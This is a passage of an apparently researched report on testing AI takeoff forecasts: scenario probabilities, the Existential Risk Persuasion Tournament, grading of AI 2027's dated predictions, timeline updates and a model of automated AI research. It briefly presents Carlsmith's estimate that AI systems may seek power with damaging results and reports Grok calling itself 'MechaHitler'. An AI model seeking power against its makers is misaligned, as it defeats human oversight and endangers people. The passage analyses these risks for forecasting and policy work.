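| Warnings do not change policy | A government imposes a binding limit after a worrying test or a near miss, before many people are hurt | Hearings, speeches and new voluntary pledges |

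Officials' learning of developments too late is probably the easiest failure to correct, since fixing it doesn't require foreign governments to cooperate. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams in a government project report at regular intervals, after each specified increase in computing power and whenever a model shows a listed capability. She also cites a system that American agencies set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time that critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

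Theft is the hardest to judge from outside. Companies may not notice a successful theft, and those that do have reasons to keep it quiet, so years without a public case would prove very little. A failed attempt by a capable test team is better evidence, but only for the methods the team tried. Verification is also difficult to judge, because rival governments would have to cooperate before anyone could test it. If they refused, outsiders could not tell whether inspection was impossible or the governments just didn't want it.

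## How can a scenario be tested before it has played out?

The chance that a long story comes true in full depends heavily on how likely each step is. Ten independent steps at 80 per cent each have about an 11 per cent chance of all happening, while ten at 95 per cent have about a 60 per cent chance. Few people can tell just by thinking whether a claim about, say, a president's reaction deserves 80 or 95 per cent, yet across ten steps that difference can make the whole story unlikely or more likely than not.

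### Steps that depend on each other

The steps of a takeoff scenario are not independent, because several of them have the same cause. If AI turns out to be good at research, then rapid progress, a widening lead and alarm in the rival capital all become more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is good at research, and that each of the ten steps has a 95 per cent chance if it is and a 65 per cent chance if it isn't. Each step then has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the whole scenario has a 31 per cent chance, compared with 11 per cent if the steps were independent. Nearly all of that 31 per cent comes from the case where AI is good at research.

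Dependence between events can also lower a scenario's odds. In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2 helps China keep up. But a real theft on that scale would probably make American officials more willing to take control of the company, and the story works only if they leave OpenBrain in charge.

An author can allow for this by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did so for the risk that AI systems seek power in ways their makers did not intend. Hadshar, who has written about forecasts of AI risk with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives his figures for 2070:

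- 65 per cent that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically
- 80 per cent that there are strong incentives to build and use them
- 40 per cent that it is much harder to build ones that don't seek power than ones that do but still look attractive to use
- 65 per cent that some of them then seek power with very damaging results

The product is about 14 per cent. Many different histories would satisfy each of Carlsmith's steps, but a 6–4 vote in a particular month is a much narrower step.

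Splitting an event into steps can also make it seem less likely than it is. People seldom give a step a probability of 99 per cent, even when it nearly follows from the one before, so a critic can make almost any outcome look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. The calculation also covers only one route to the outcome, and there may be others.

Vivid detail can make people overrate a story's chances, and takeoff scenarios are full of details that give reasons for the events they describe. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others about the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, even though both events together cannot be more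 likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and people seem to have judged the probability by how coherent the story was.

An unlikely sequence of events can still be useful if its lesson holds when the details change. Suppose DeepCent builds its own model instead of stealing one, and the committee votes 7–3. If OpenBrain still feels unable to pause, the lesson didn't depend on those details. If it would pause with a one-year lead, readers should argue about the size of the lead.

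In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare possible futures by the welfare people would have in them. Assuming a realistic aversion to risk, they conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety. If extra wealth could add to welfare without limit, the expected gains from AI could outweigh the loss from extinction, but substantial spending to reduce the risk would still be worthwhile. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, such arguments can justify almost any precaution. Money spent on remote dangers is not available for present problems, and badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones.

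### What an observation is worth

The simplest way to test a scenario is to check its dated predictions against events, as the AI Futures Project has begun to do for *AI 2027*. But a correct prediction supports a scenario only if the outcome was less likely under competing scenarios.

Suppose someone gives scenario A a 20 per cent chance and its rivals 80 per cent between them, so the odds are 1 to 4. Then something happens that was twice as likely under A as under the rivals. The odds become 2 to 4, and A rises to 33 per cent. If the event was equally likely under all of them, A stays at 20 per cent, even if the event was dramatic. *AI 2027* and "Big AI" both include an early 50 per cent speed-up in research, so observing one would not help decide between them.

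A fair test must also be able to count against A. Suppose the event had a 60 per cent chance of happening by the deadline under A and a 30 per cent chance under the rivals. If the deadline passes without it, the probability of A should fall from 20 to 12.5 per cent. Supporters are not testing A if they would raise its probability after the event but leave it at 20 per cent when the event fails to happen.

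Observations that distinguish rival views can be hard to find. People who expect a gradual takeoff and people who expect a sudden one both think that AI will do a growing share of AI research. Sarma and colleagues point out that even a rapidly growing share wouldn't prove that progress was speeding up, because firms may need the extra automation just to keep up their present pace. The AI researcher Paul Christiano offers a clearer test by defining a gradual takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. But a takeoff inside a laboratory could be over before anyone had the economic figures.

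### Signposts and conditional questions

A signpost is an observation that people agree in advance would be a reason to reconsider a scenario. Agreeing early stops them from deciding afterwards that the result never mattered. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signposts that would call slower scenarios into question: AI that completes, by itself, software projects that take several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second needs a definition before anyone can use it, because a firm might automate half of its coding long before it automates half of its decisions about what to study.

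Sarma and colleagues advise against treating signposts as "trip wires" that trigger an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached other thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, but none of these changed policy dramatically on its own. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. This is a good reason to keep policy flexible, but a government can still write down in advance that a certain result would raise its estimate of an early takeoff from 20 to 40 per cent.

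A conditional forecast estimates the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a treaty by 2030 if research is automated by 2028. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts like this, including ones that compare investments or diplomatic strategies, because officials can use them to see what a decision might change.

Anyone can check such forecasts for consistency before 2028. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of automation at 30 per cent, and the chance of a treaty at 20 per cent if automation happens and 5 per cent if it doesn't. The overall chance of a treaty must then be 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 per cent. If the forecaster elsewhere puts it at 25 per cent, at least one of the numbers is wrong. If automation arrives on time, the forecaster should then put the chance of a treaty at 20 per cent, unless something else has changed.

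Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes about. Such a forecast also doesn't show whether the condition causes the outcome. A forecaster might expect less danger in futures with a treaty only because governments sign treaties when relations are already good.

### How far to trust the forecasters

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can check this for AGI, a single event that has not happened. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Calibration on short, well-defined questions might not carry over to AGI. There is also no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the subject relative to superforecasters'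 knowledge of how to forecast.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, provide results sooner, but they become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a set of questions on 57 subjects. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent, against around 90 per cent for human experts. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and many later models have clustered in the high 80s, so the test is now of little use for comparing them. Some questions may also have leaked into the training data. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed it 57 per cent of the time. A scenario may therefore predict a score correctly but still be wrong about the ability the test is meant to measure.

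The people who produce the evidence are not always independent of the companies it concerns. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned model to a public leaderboard, and it differed substantially from the version the company released.

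Forecasters also influence one another. Sarma and colleagues consider the shift towards earlier dates for AGI a strong signal, partly because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power, which they call independent methods. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to the same errors. This weakens the signal, because agreement between a survey respondent, a bettor and a modeller is weaker evidence if all three have read the same influential report. Their review may have a similar problem, because language models drafted most of it, under human review, and had probably been trained on many of the forecasts they were summarising.

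Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips improve steadily became a target for the industry, because each company expected its competitors to keep up that pace. A forecast of early AGI can attract money and talent that bring AGI closer, and a scenario about a race may persuade each government that the other is already racing. A scenario can also prevent what it predicts if officials read it and sign a treaty. Its authors could then reasonably call the failed prediction a success, but they could say the same after any failure. A conditional forecast is harder to excuse. Suppose the authors predict a disaster only on condition that no government limits development by 2028. A treaty that limits it in 2027 would void the forecast, but if no government acts and the disaster still doesn't happen, they can't say their warning prevented it.

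### Why months of argument changed few minds

Until there are AGI outcomes to score forecasts against, one alternative is to have people with opposing views try to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or related risks, and others were superforecasters. They made and revised forecasts over four stages, working in teams and writing out their reasons. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuading others. On questions about the years after 2030, the institute scored participants on how well they predicted each other's forecasts, because it could not wait for the outcomes.

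That method, called reciprocal scoring, is somewhat linked to accuracy over short periods, but nobody knows whether it works over decades. Superforecasters scored better than experts, and people with better scores gave lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar explains that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

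In the final forecasts, the median AI expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it a 0.38 per cent chance. Extinction included any fall in population below 5,000. Few participants had changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people seek evidence that confirms their views, especially when their forecasts won't be checked soon. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

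Participants who commented on the institute's announcement had more ordinary explanations. They said that replies could take more than a week, people wrote their notes hastily, and most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. Some thought that team loyalty made people stubborn, or that experts had reasons to overrate the risk and superforecasters to underrate it. The choice of experts may also have mattered, since about 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

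Another obstacle was that the people most and least worried about AI expected much the same near future, and events that both sides expect cannot show which side is right. The original report, which a commenter quotes, found surprisingly high agreement between the two groups on 45 shorter-run indicators.

The dispute was also not mainly about when AGI would arrive. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent, so this assumption reduced the gap only from a factor of nine to a factor of six. The comparison is rough because fewer than 25 experts answered and the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had.

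The institute has since graded 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Progress in AI surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. They had given the results on four AI tests an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while the experts had given them 24.6 per cent. For each result, the experts' probability was two to four times as high. All four results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the results as independent.

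Across all the graded questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple prediction that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* also found no clear relation between accuracy and a person's view of the long-run risks. The results so far therefore give little reason to prefer either side's view on extinction.

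### Testing claims about institutions

Forecasters test claims about institutions far less than claims about technology. The tournament's teams argued both that regulation would reduce the risk from AI and that it would not. But the institute's list of subjects for the graded questions includes only bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI progress, not how governments regulate AI. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring reasoning, research automation, economic use, investment in computing power and abilities that affect national security. None of these would show whether a government can restrain a company or inspect a rival.

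This is partly because researchers can test a new model within days of its release, whereas a treaty may take years, and people may then dispute whether it is binding. Institutional claims are also easy to get right for the wrong reason. "No binding AI treaty by the end of next year" will probably come true whether governments are incapable of agreement or just slow, so the outcome wouldn't show which view is right. A useful question is about what institutions do under pressure.

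| Loose claim | Testable version | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments learn late | If a leading firm announces before 2029 that AI does most of its research, had a government body tested that model before the firm used it for research? | Dated records from the firm and the testers |
| Rivals cannot verify restraint | If the United States and China sign an AI agreement before 2029, will it let each side inspect the other's data centres? | The published text |
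| Warnings do not change policy | If an AI accident causes at least $1 billion of damage before 2029, will the developer's home government impose a binding limit on AI development within 12 months? | A law or order in force, and an agreed estimate of the damage |

Supporters and critics should put probabilities on the answers beforehand. For the third question, suppose that a binding limit has a 5 per cent chance of following each accident if governments generally ignore warnings, and a 30 per cent chance if they generally learn from them. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that governments ignore warnings should drop to 40 per cent if a limit follows the first accident, but rise only to 84 per cent if it doesn't. After three accidents without a limit, they should be 91 per cent sure, provided that the accidents were independent tests. Three accidents under the same president would be weaker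 evidence about governments in general.

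## How have the dated predictions turned out?

The easiest claims in *AI 2027* to check are those with a number and a date, such as a test score by mid-2025. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. By November, the team thought AI was speeding up AI research earlier than it does in the story.

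### How the grading works

The pace multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted, so 0.5 means events are moving half as fast as predicted. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading valuations reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after about six months, so the multiplier is roughly 2/6, or 0.33. This result is sensitive to timing because a private company's valuation usually changes only when investors buy shares. If the deal that set the $500 billion valuation had come two months earlier, the multiplier would have been 0.5.

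The authors graded 15 individual predictions, with a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. The authors didn't want that subject to dominate, because most of their uncertainty concerns what AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power, which other measures track directly. They therefore averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58 to 66 per cent, depending on the method.

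The choice makes a large difference because computing power was mostly on schedule. With an overall mean of 75 per cent, if the seven computing predictions averaged 100 per cent, the other eight averaged only about 53 per cent.

### Where progress was fast and where it was slow

| Measure | Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85 per cent by mid-year, up from 72 | 74.5 per cent |
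| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion by October (OpenAI) |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | A rising curve, published in two versions | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Computing power | Continued rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
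| Speed-up of AI research from AI | A growing multiplier | Behind |

The test score prediction was the clearest miss. By mid-2025, the best score had risen 2.5 points, against a predicted 13. It had reached 81 per cent by the end of the year, still below the level predicted for mid-2025.

The time horizon in the fourth row is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures it on coding tasks. The graph first shared with *AI 2027* contained an error, and real progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on it. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a correct curve from the same model, one that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. A newer model by the same authors would have given a figure between the two.

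All three comparisons use the same measurements, so the disagreement is only about what the prediction was. The corrected curve better reflects what the model implied, but a strict assessment would use the published graph, because that is what readers saw.

The research speed-up is even harder to grade, since both the prediction and the outcome are the authors' own estimates. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so their figure for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original figure for the start of the story. A critic pointed out online that the project's own estimate put the speed-up at only 17 per cent of the level predicted for that point, and that the 65 per cent came mainly from measures such as test scores and data centres. One of the authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is evidence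 that customers find AI useful, but only indirect evidence of how much it speeds up research.

The authors guess that no company has trained a model with substantially more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They are very unsure, because companies keep these figures private.

Most of the descriptive predictions were fairly accurate. *AI 2027* predicted personal assistants that could order a meal but would struggle to find users, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, fitted that description. It also predicted that coding agents would start to change programmers' work, and that people would give them instructions through office chat programs. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of over $500 million, although few people seem to have used office chat programs to instruct such agents. OpenAI and Anthropic raised their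 official ratings of how much their models could help someone make biological weapons at roughly the predicted time.

Two descriptive predictions did worse. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading American companies would be three to nine months apart, but they were at most about two months apart. It also predicted that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users prompted them. xAI's chatbot Grok then called itself "MechaHitler". The authors could not decide how much this counted against the prediction, because users had provoked some of the behaviour.

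### From a pace to a date

The takeoff in *AI 2027* fills the year 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the figure given by averaging the predictions by category, the takeoff would start about 32 months after publication, in late 2027, and end after about 51 months, in mid-2029. At 84 per cent, the median of the individual predictions, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028. Averaging by category therefore puts the start seven months later and the end a year later than using the median.

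They also expected growth in research staff and in computing power for training to slow. When they allowed for this, their modelled takeoff date moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out any help AI might give with designing and making chips, and including that help would make the dates earlier.

This kind of rescaling assumes that events follow the same path as the story at a constant fraction of its speed. That is reasonable for revenue or computing power over a year or two, but odd for a takeoff, in which progress is supposed to speed up once AI does the research. A multiplier from 2025, when people still did most of that work, is little help in predicting how sharply progress would speed up.

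### Forecasts that moved in both directions

The authors had expected a pace below 1. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post that accompanied the scenario, suggested treating it as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning they saw roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. During 2025, they pushed their forecasts later. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2033 in July to 2035 in November. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had, largely because they now expected less help from AI before that point. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) repeated that they could not "confidently predict a specific year".

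Then the dates moved forward again. The table gives each author's median. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a firm would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Because these milestones differ, the last row is not directly comparable with the rows above it.

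| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave new forecasts and a second grading, which put real progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace.

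The second grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also estimated the research speed-up separately for public and internal AI systems, which the first grading had not done. Part of the rise from 65 per cent may come from the new selection of predictions, because removing one of the worst results raises an average even if nothing else changes. There is still a case for dropping old predictions, since they become less informative as newer ones fall due.

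The largest numerical miss in August was public concern about AI, as measured by one survey. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* suggests that this may have been the wrong survey to use, since AI does seem to matter more to people than it did a year earlier. The scenario also missed on China. It predicted that by August the Chinese government would have begun to merge the country's AI projects and made acquiring chips a high priority. The update reports no sign of this, though its authors say they aren't experts on China. The pace multiplier leaves such errors out, so a scenario can be wrong about what a government does even if every measured quantity is moving at 75 per cent of its predicted speed.

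The August forecasts relied mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 at the automated coder milestone. He assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

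Small changes in these inputs change the date a lot. After a correction for one unusually strong model, surveys of Anthropic's staff imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. If the uplift in August was only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, the date would be May 2029. METR thinks its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in a study where they might have to work without it.

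The authors also made forecasts from revenue and from time horizons, and were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The methods use different data, but the same people chose the inputs for each, and they concede that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The range of each forecast is probably more informative than its median. Lifland, for example, gave an 80 per cent chance that an automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070.

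The August update also made the forecasts explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, without firms or governments holding back. Earlier material had implied that the dates allowed for delays such as government intervention, although some of the authors had assumed they did not. Under the explicit condition, a deliberate pause that delayed the milestones would not count against the forecasts.

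### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They relied mainly on a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

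Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, and they judged this pace to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The comparison makes sense if about half of ordinary progress comes from added computing power, as it does in the story. Research would then have to be about 2.4 times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. In *AI 2027*, the research multiplier is only 1.9 at the end of 2026.

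All of the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the authors call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

They reached the 2027 date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
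|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
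| Keeping only the model runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods all depend on METR's report, on what Anthropic or its staff have said about their own work, or on both, so an error there would move several dates at once. The last method is the most exposed to such an error. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Keeping only the matching runs therefore discards nearly all of them, and it treats METR's estimate as exact. Also requiring the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May moved the predicted date later.

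METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration by a factor of 1.3 to 3. At the bottom of that range, AI would account for a factor of about 1.2, and reality would be behind the scenario instead of ahead of it.

If investigators report a result that a forecaster thought very unlikely, the report is some evidence against the forecaster's model, but the low forecast is also some reason to doubt the report. Suppose, for illustration, that a speed-up of at least 1.7 had a prior chance of 4 per cent, and that investigators would report one 80 per cent of the time if it was real and 10 per cent of the time if it wasn't. After such a report, the chance that the speed-up is real is about 25 per cent. The forecasters have good reasons to trust their model less than this example implies, since they had already corrected it several times. They also say that they published in a hurry and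 may have made modelling mistakes, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Their explanations of why the model failed are still highly preliminary.

### Disagreement about the new dates

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 per cent. He thinks many people should have revised their dates months sooner, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress. He also thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year. Planning for both cases seems sensible, since one author's median for the same milestone can move from about 2030 to 2027 in three months.

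Tadepalli (2026), who had earlier written a largely supportive explanation of METR's report, raises a more basic objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. The report covers the automation of AI research but contains no evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts at everything else. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often think this step will be slow, for example because data from other fields is hard to collect. If they are right, the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher could come true while the forecast for AI that outperforms experts in every field fails.

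Tadepalli also doubts that AI's help explains most of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If Anthropic increased that power at twice the usual rate, progress in one model would be 24 per cent faster with no extra help from AI. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast, but even a factor of seven would imply that the company would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers what share of staff they would give up rather than go back from the newest AI to an older model. The median answer was 40 per cent, which implies a factor of about 1.3, not counting whatever help the older model already gave.

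Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds a slower pace in OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI for real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* projected. He attributes the gap to the tests that forecasters extrapolate from, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so the two companies may differ, or METR and OpenAI may have measured different things. Neither possibility supports treating one company's figures as the pace of the whole field.

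### How other forecasters did

Like the AI Futures Project, respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 by AI Digest, a group that explains AI to the public, expected too much of SWE-bench. They predicted a score of 88 per cent by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 per cent. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, predicting about half the actual figure. It is therefore misleading to describe forecasters as simply too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI progress.

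Most of the survey's 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They were not a cross-section of experts, and tended to be early in their careers, to expect advanced AI fairly soon and to see a high risk of catastrophe. People with such views would probably expect high test scores, so their error on SWE-bench is not surprising. Their error on revenue is more interesting because their general outlook would suggest the opposite error.

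Forecasters with other outlooks have erred in the other direction. The experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament underestimated progress in AI, as did an older model of AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, now at METR. By one later assessment, her model was about right on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year when the true figure was nearer 200 per cent. One wrong input like this can make a model miss badly even if most of the others are right. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and the second a 243-fold one.

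### Marking one's own work

People who write a scenario are poorly placed to grade it, because they decide which sentences count as predictions, how to combine the results, which items to drop and what vague words meant. *AI 2027* said that companies would update their models "frequently", and the grading cited more frequent releases as support. One reader had taken the prediction to mean retraining every day or week and gave it a B or B minus. The grading also gives the leading company an advantage of up to two months without naming the company. The same reader asked how anyone could grade that claim when different companies lead in different areas.

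There is also evidence that the authors graded honestly. In the first round they chose the method that gave the lowest score, disclosed the error in their graph and published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction. Outsiders can check the figures for revenue, valuation and test scores more easily than the research speed-up, which matters most for a takeoff. An independent grader who fixed the list of predictions and the method in advance would remove most of these doubts.

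Easy predictions can inflate a scenario's score even if the grader is independent. Some of the descriptive passages in *AI 2027* were already true when it came out, such as the one explaining how companies train a model to follow a written specification. *AI 2027* acknowledges this and calls it an easy prediction. If a scenario makes 20 statements, ten of which are already true, and gets five of the other ten right, it scores 75 per cent, even though it did no better than chance on the statements that could have gone either way.

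Numerical predictions can also score fairly well just because an existing trend continues. Suppose a scenario predicts that a quantity will triple in a year, when it has long been doubling every year. If it doubles again, the pace multiplier is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. So a score near 65 per cent could mean that the scenario is coming true slowly, or only that the old trend has continued. To tell the two apart, a grader would have to score a simple extrapolation of past trends on the same questions and see whether the scenario beats it.

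This matters for *AI 2027* because its early part mostly extends existing trends. Kokotajlo has said that *AI 2027* feels more speculative to him than his 2021 scenario did at the time, because the earlier one mostly predicted business as usual and this one adds an intelligence explosion. Some of its most important claims may also be impossible to grade. A reader of the first grading objected that nobody can mark a model as "aligned" until something goes wrong, and the difference between the two endings depends on whether the model is aligned.

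Harder predictions can be checked at the end of 2026. By then, in the story, the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI makes research 1.9 times as fast. On a central path from the original model, AI also succeeds 80 per cent of the time at coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks. The authors guessed, when they published the first grading, that even these results would not make it possible to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

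## Could automated AI research produce a takeoff this fast?

AI systems that help build better AI systems form a feedback loop. A better model writes code and runs experiments faster, so its developer finds more improvements for the next model. In *AI 2027*, this loop takes AI from superhuman coding in March 2027 to superintelligence by the end of the year. But the loop can also slow down, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each further improvement takes more work. Progress speeds up only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

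### A model with one key number

Let *S* be software efficiency, the performance a firm gets from a given amount of computing power, and let *E* be research effort. A common way to model progress, borrowed from the economics of innovation, is

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *E* × *S*^(−1/*r*),

where *k* is a constant. Twice the effort brings twice the growth. But as *S* rises, the same effort brings less growth, because good ideas become harder to find.

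The number *r* is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input, meaning all the effort so far, doubles once. Doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only 1.6 times as efficient if *r* is 0.7.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, so with twice the workforce it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long.

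| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | About 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 27 years |

Ten doublings make software 1,024 times as efficient. At *r* = 2, the tenth doubling takes eight days, and the model predicts infinitely many more in the following three weeks. That is impossible, so the model must break down at some point, and it matters how far the acceleration goes before then.

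The table is based on the assumption that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. In practice, researchers duplicate each other's efforts or wait for each other's results. If doubling the workforce raises its useful output by only 50%, ten doublings at *r* = 2 take about 47 months instead of 20.

It also assumes that nobody adds chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If a fully automated laboratory's chips grew at that rate, ten doublings at *r* = 0.7 would take about three years instead of 27, and the laboratory would need about 33 times as many chips by the end. An *r* below 1 therefore rules out an explosion from software alone, but progress could still be very fast as long as somebody keeps paying for more chips.

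### Estimates of r

*r* is the number of times efficiency doubles divided by the number of times cumulative research input doubles. Tripling efficiency in a year is about 1.6 doublings, so *r* is 1.6 if input doubled that year and 0.8 if it quadrupled. Two analysts can therefore agree about how fast algorithms improve and still disagree about whether automation would cause an explosion. Input is harder to measure than efficiency because it includes the number of researchers, their skill, and the computing power for their experiments.

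In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the returns to research for several kinds of software. Some estimates were above 1 and others below, with the chess program Stockfish at about 0.8. Chess programs have unusually good records of who contributed what, but nobody knows how closely research on language models resembles work on a chess program.

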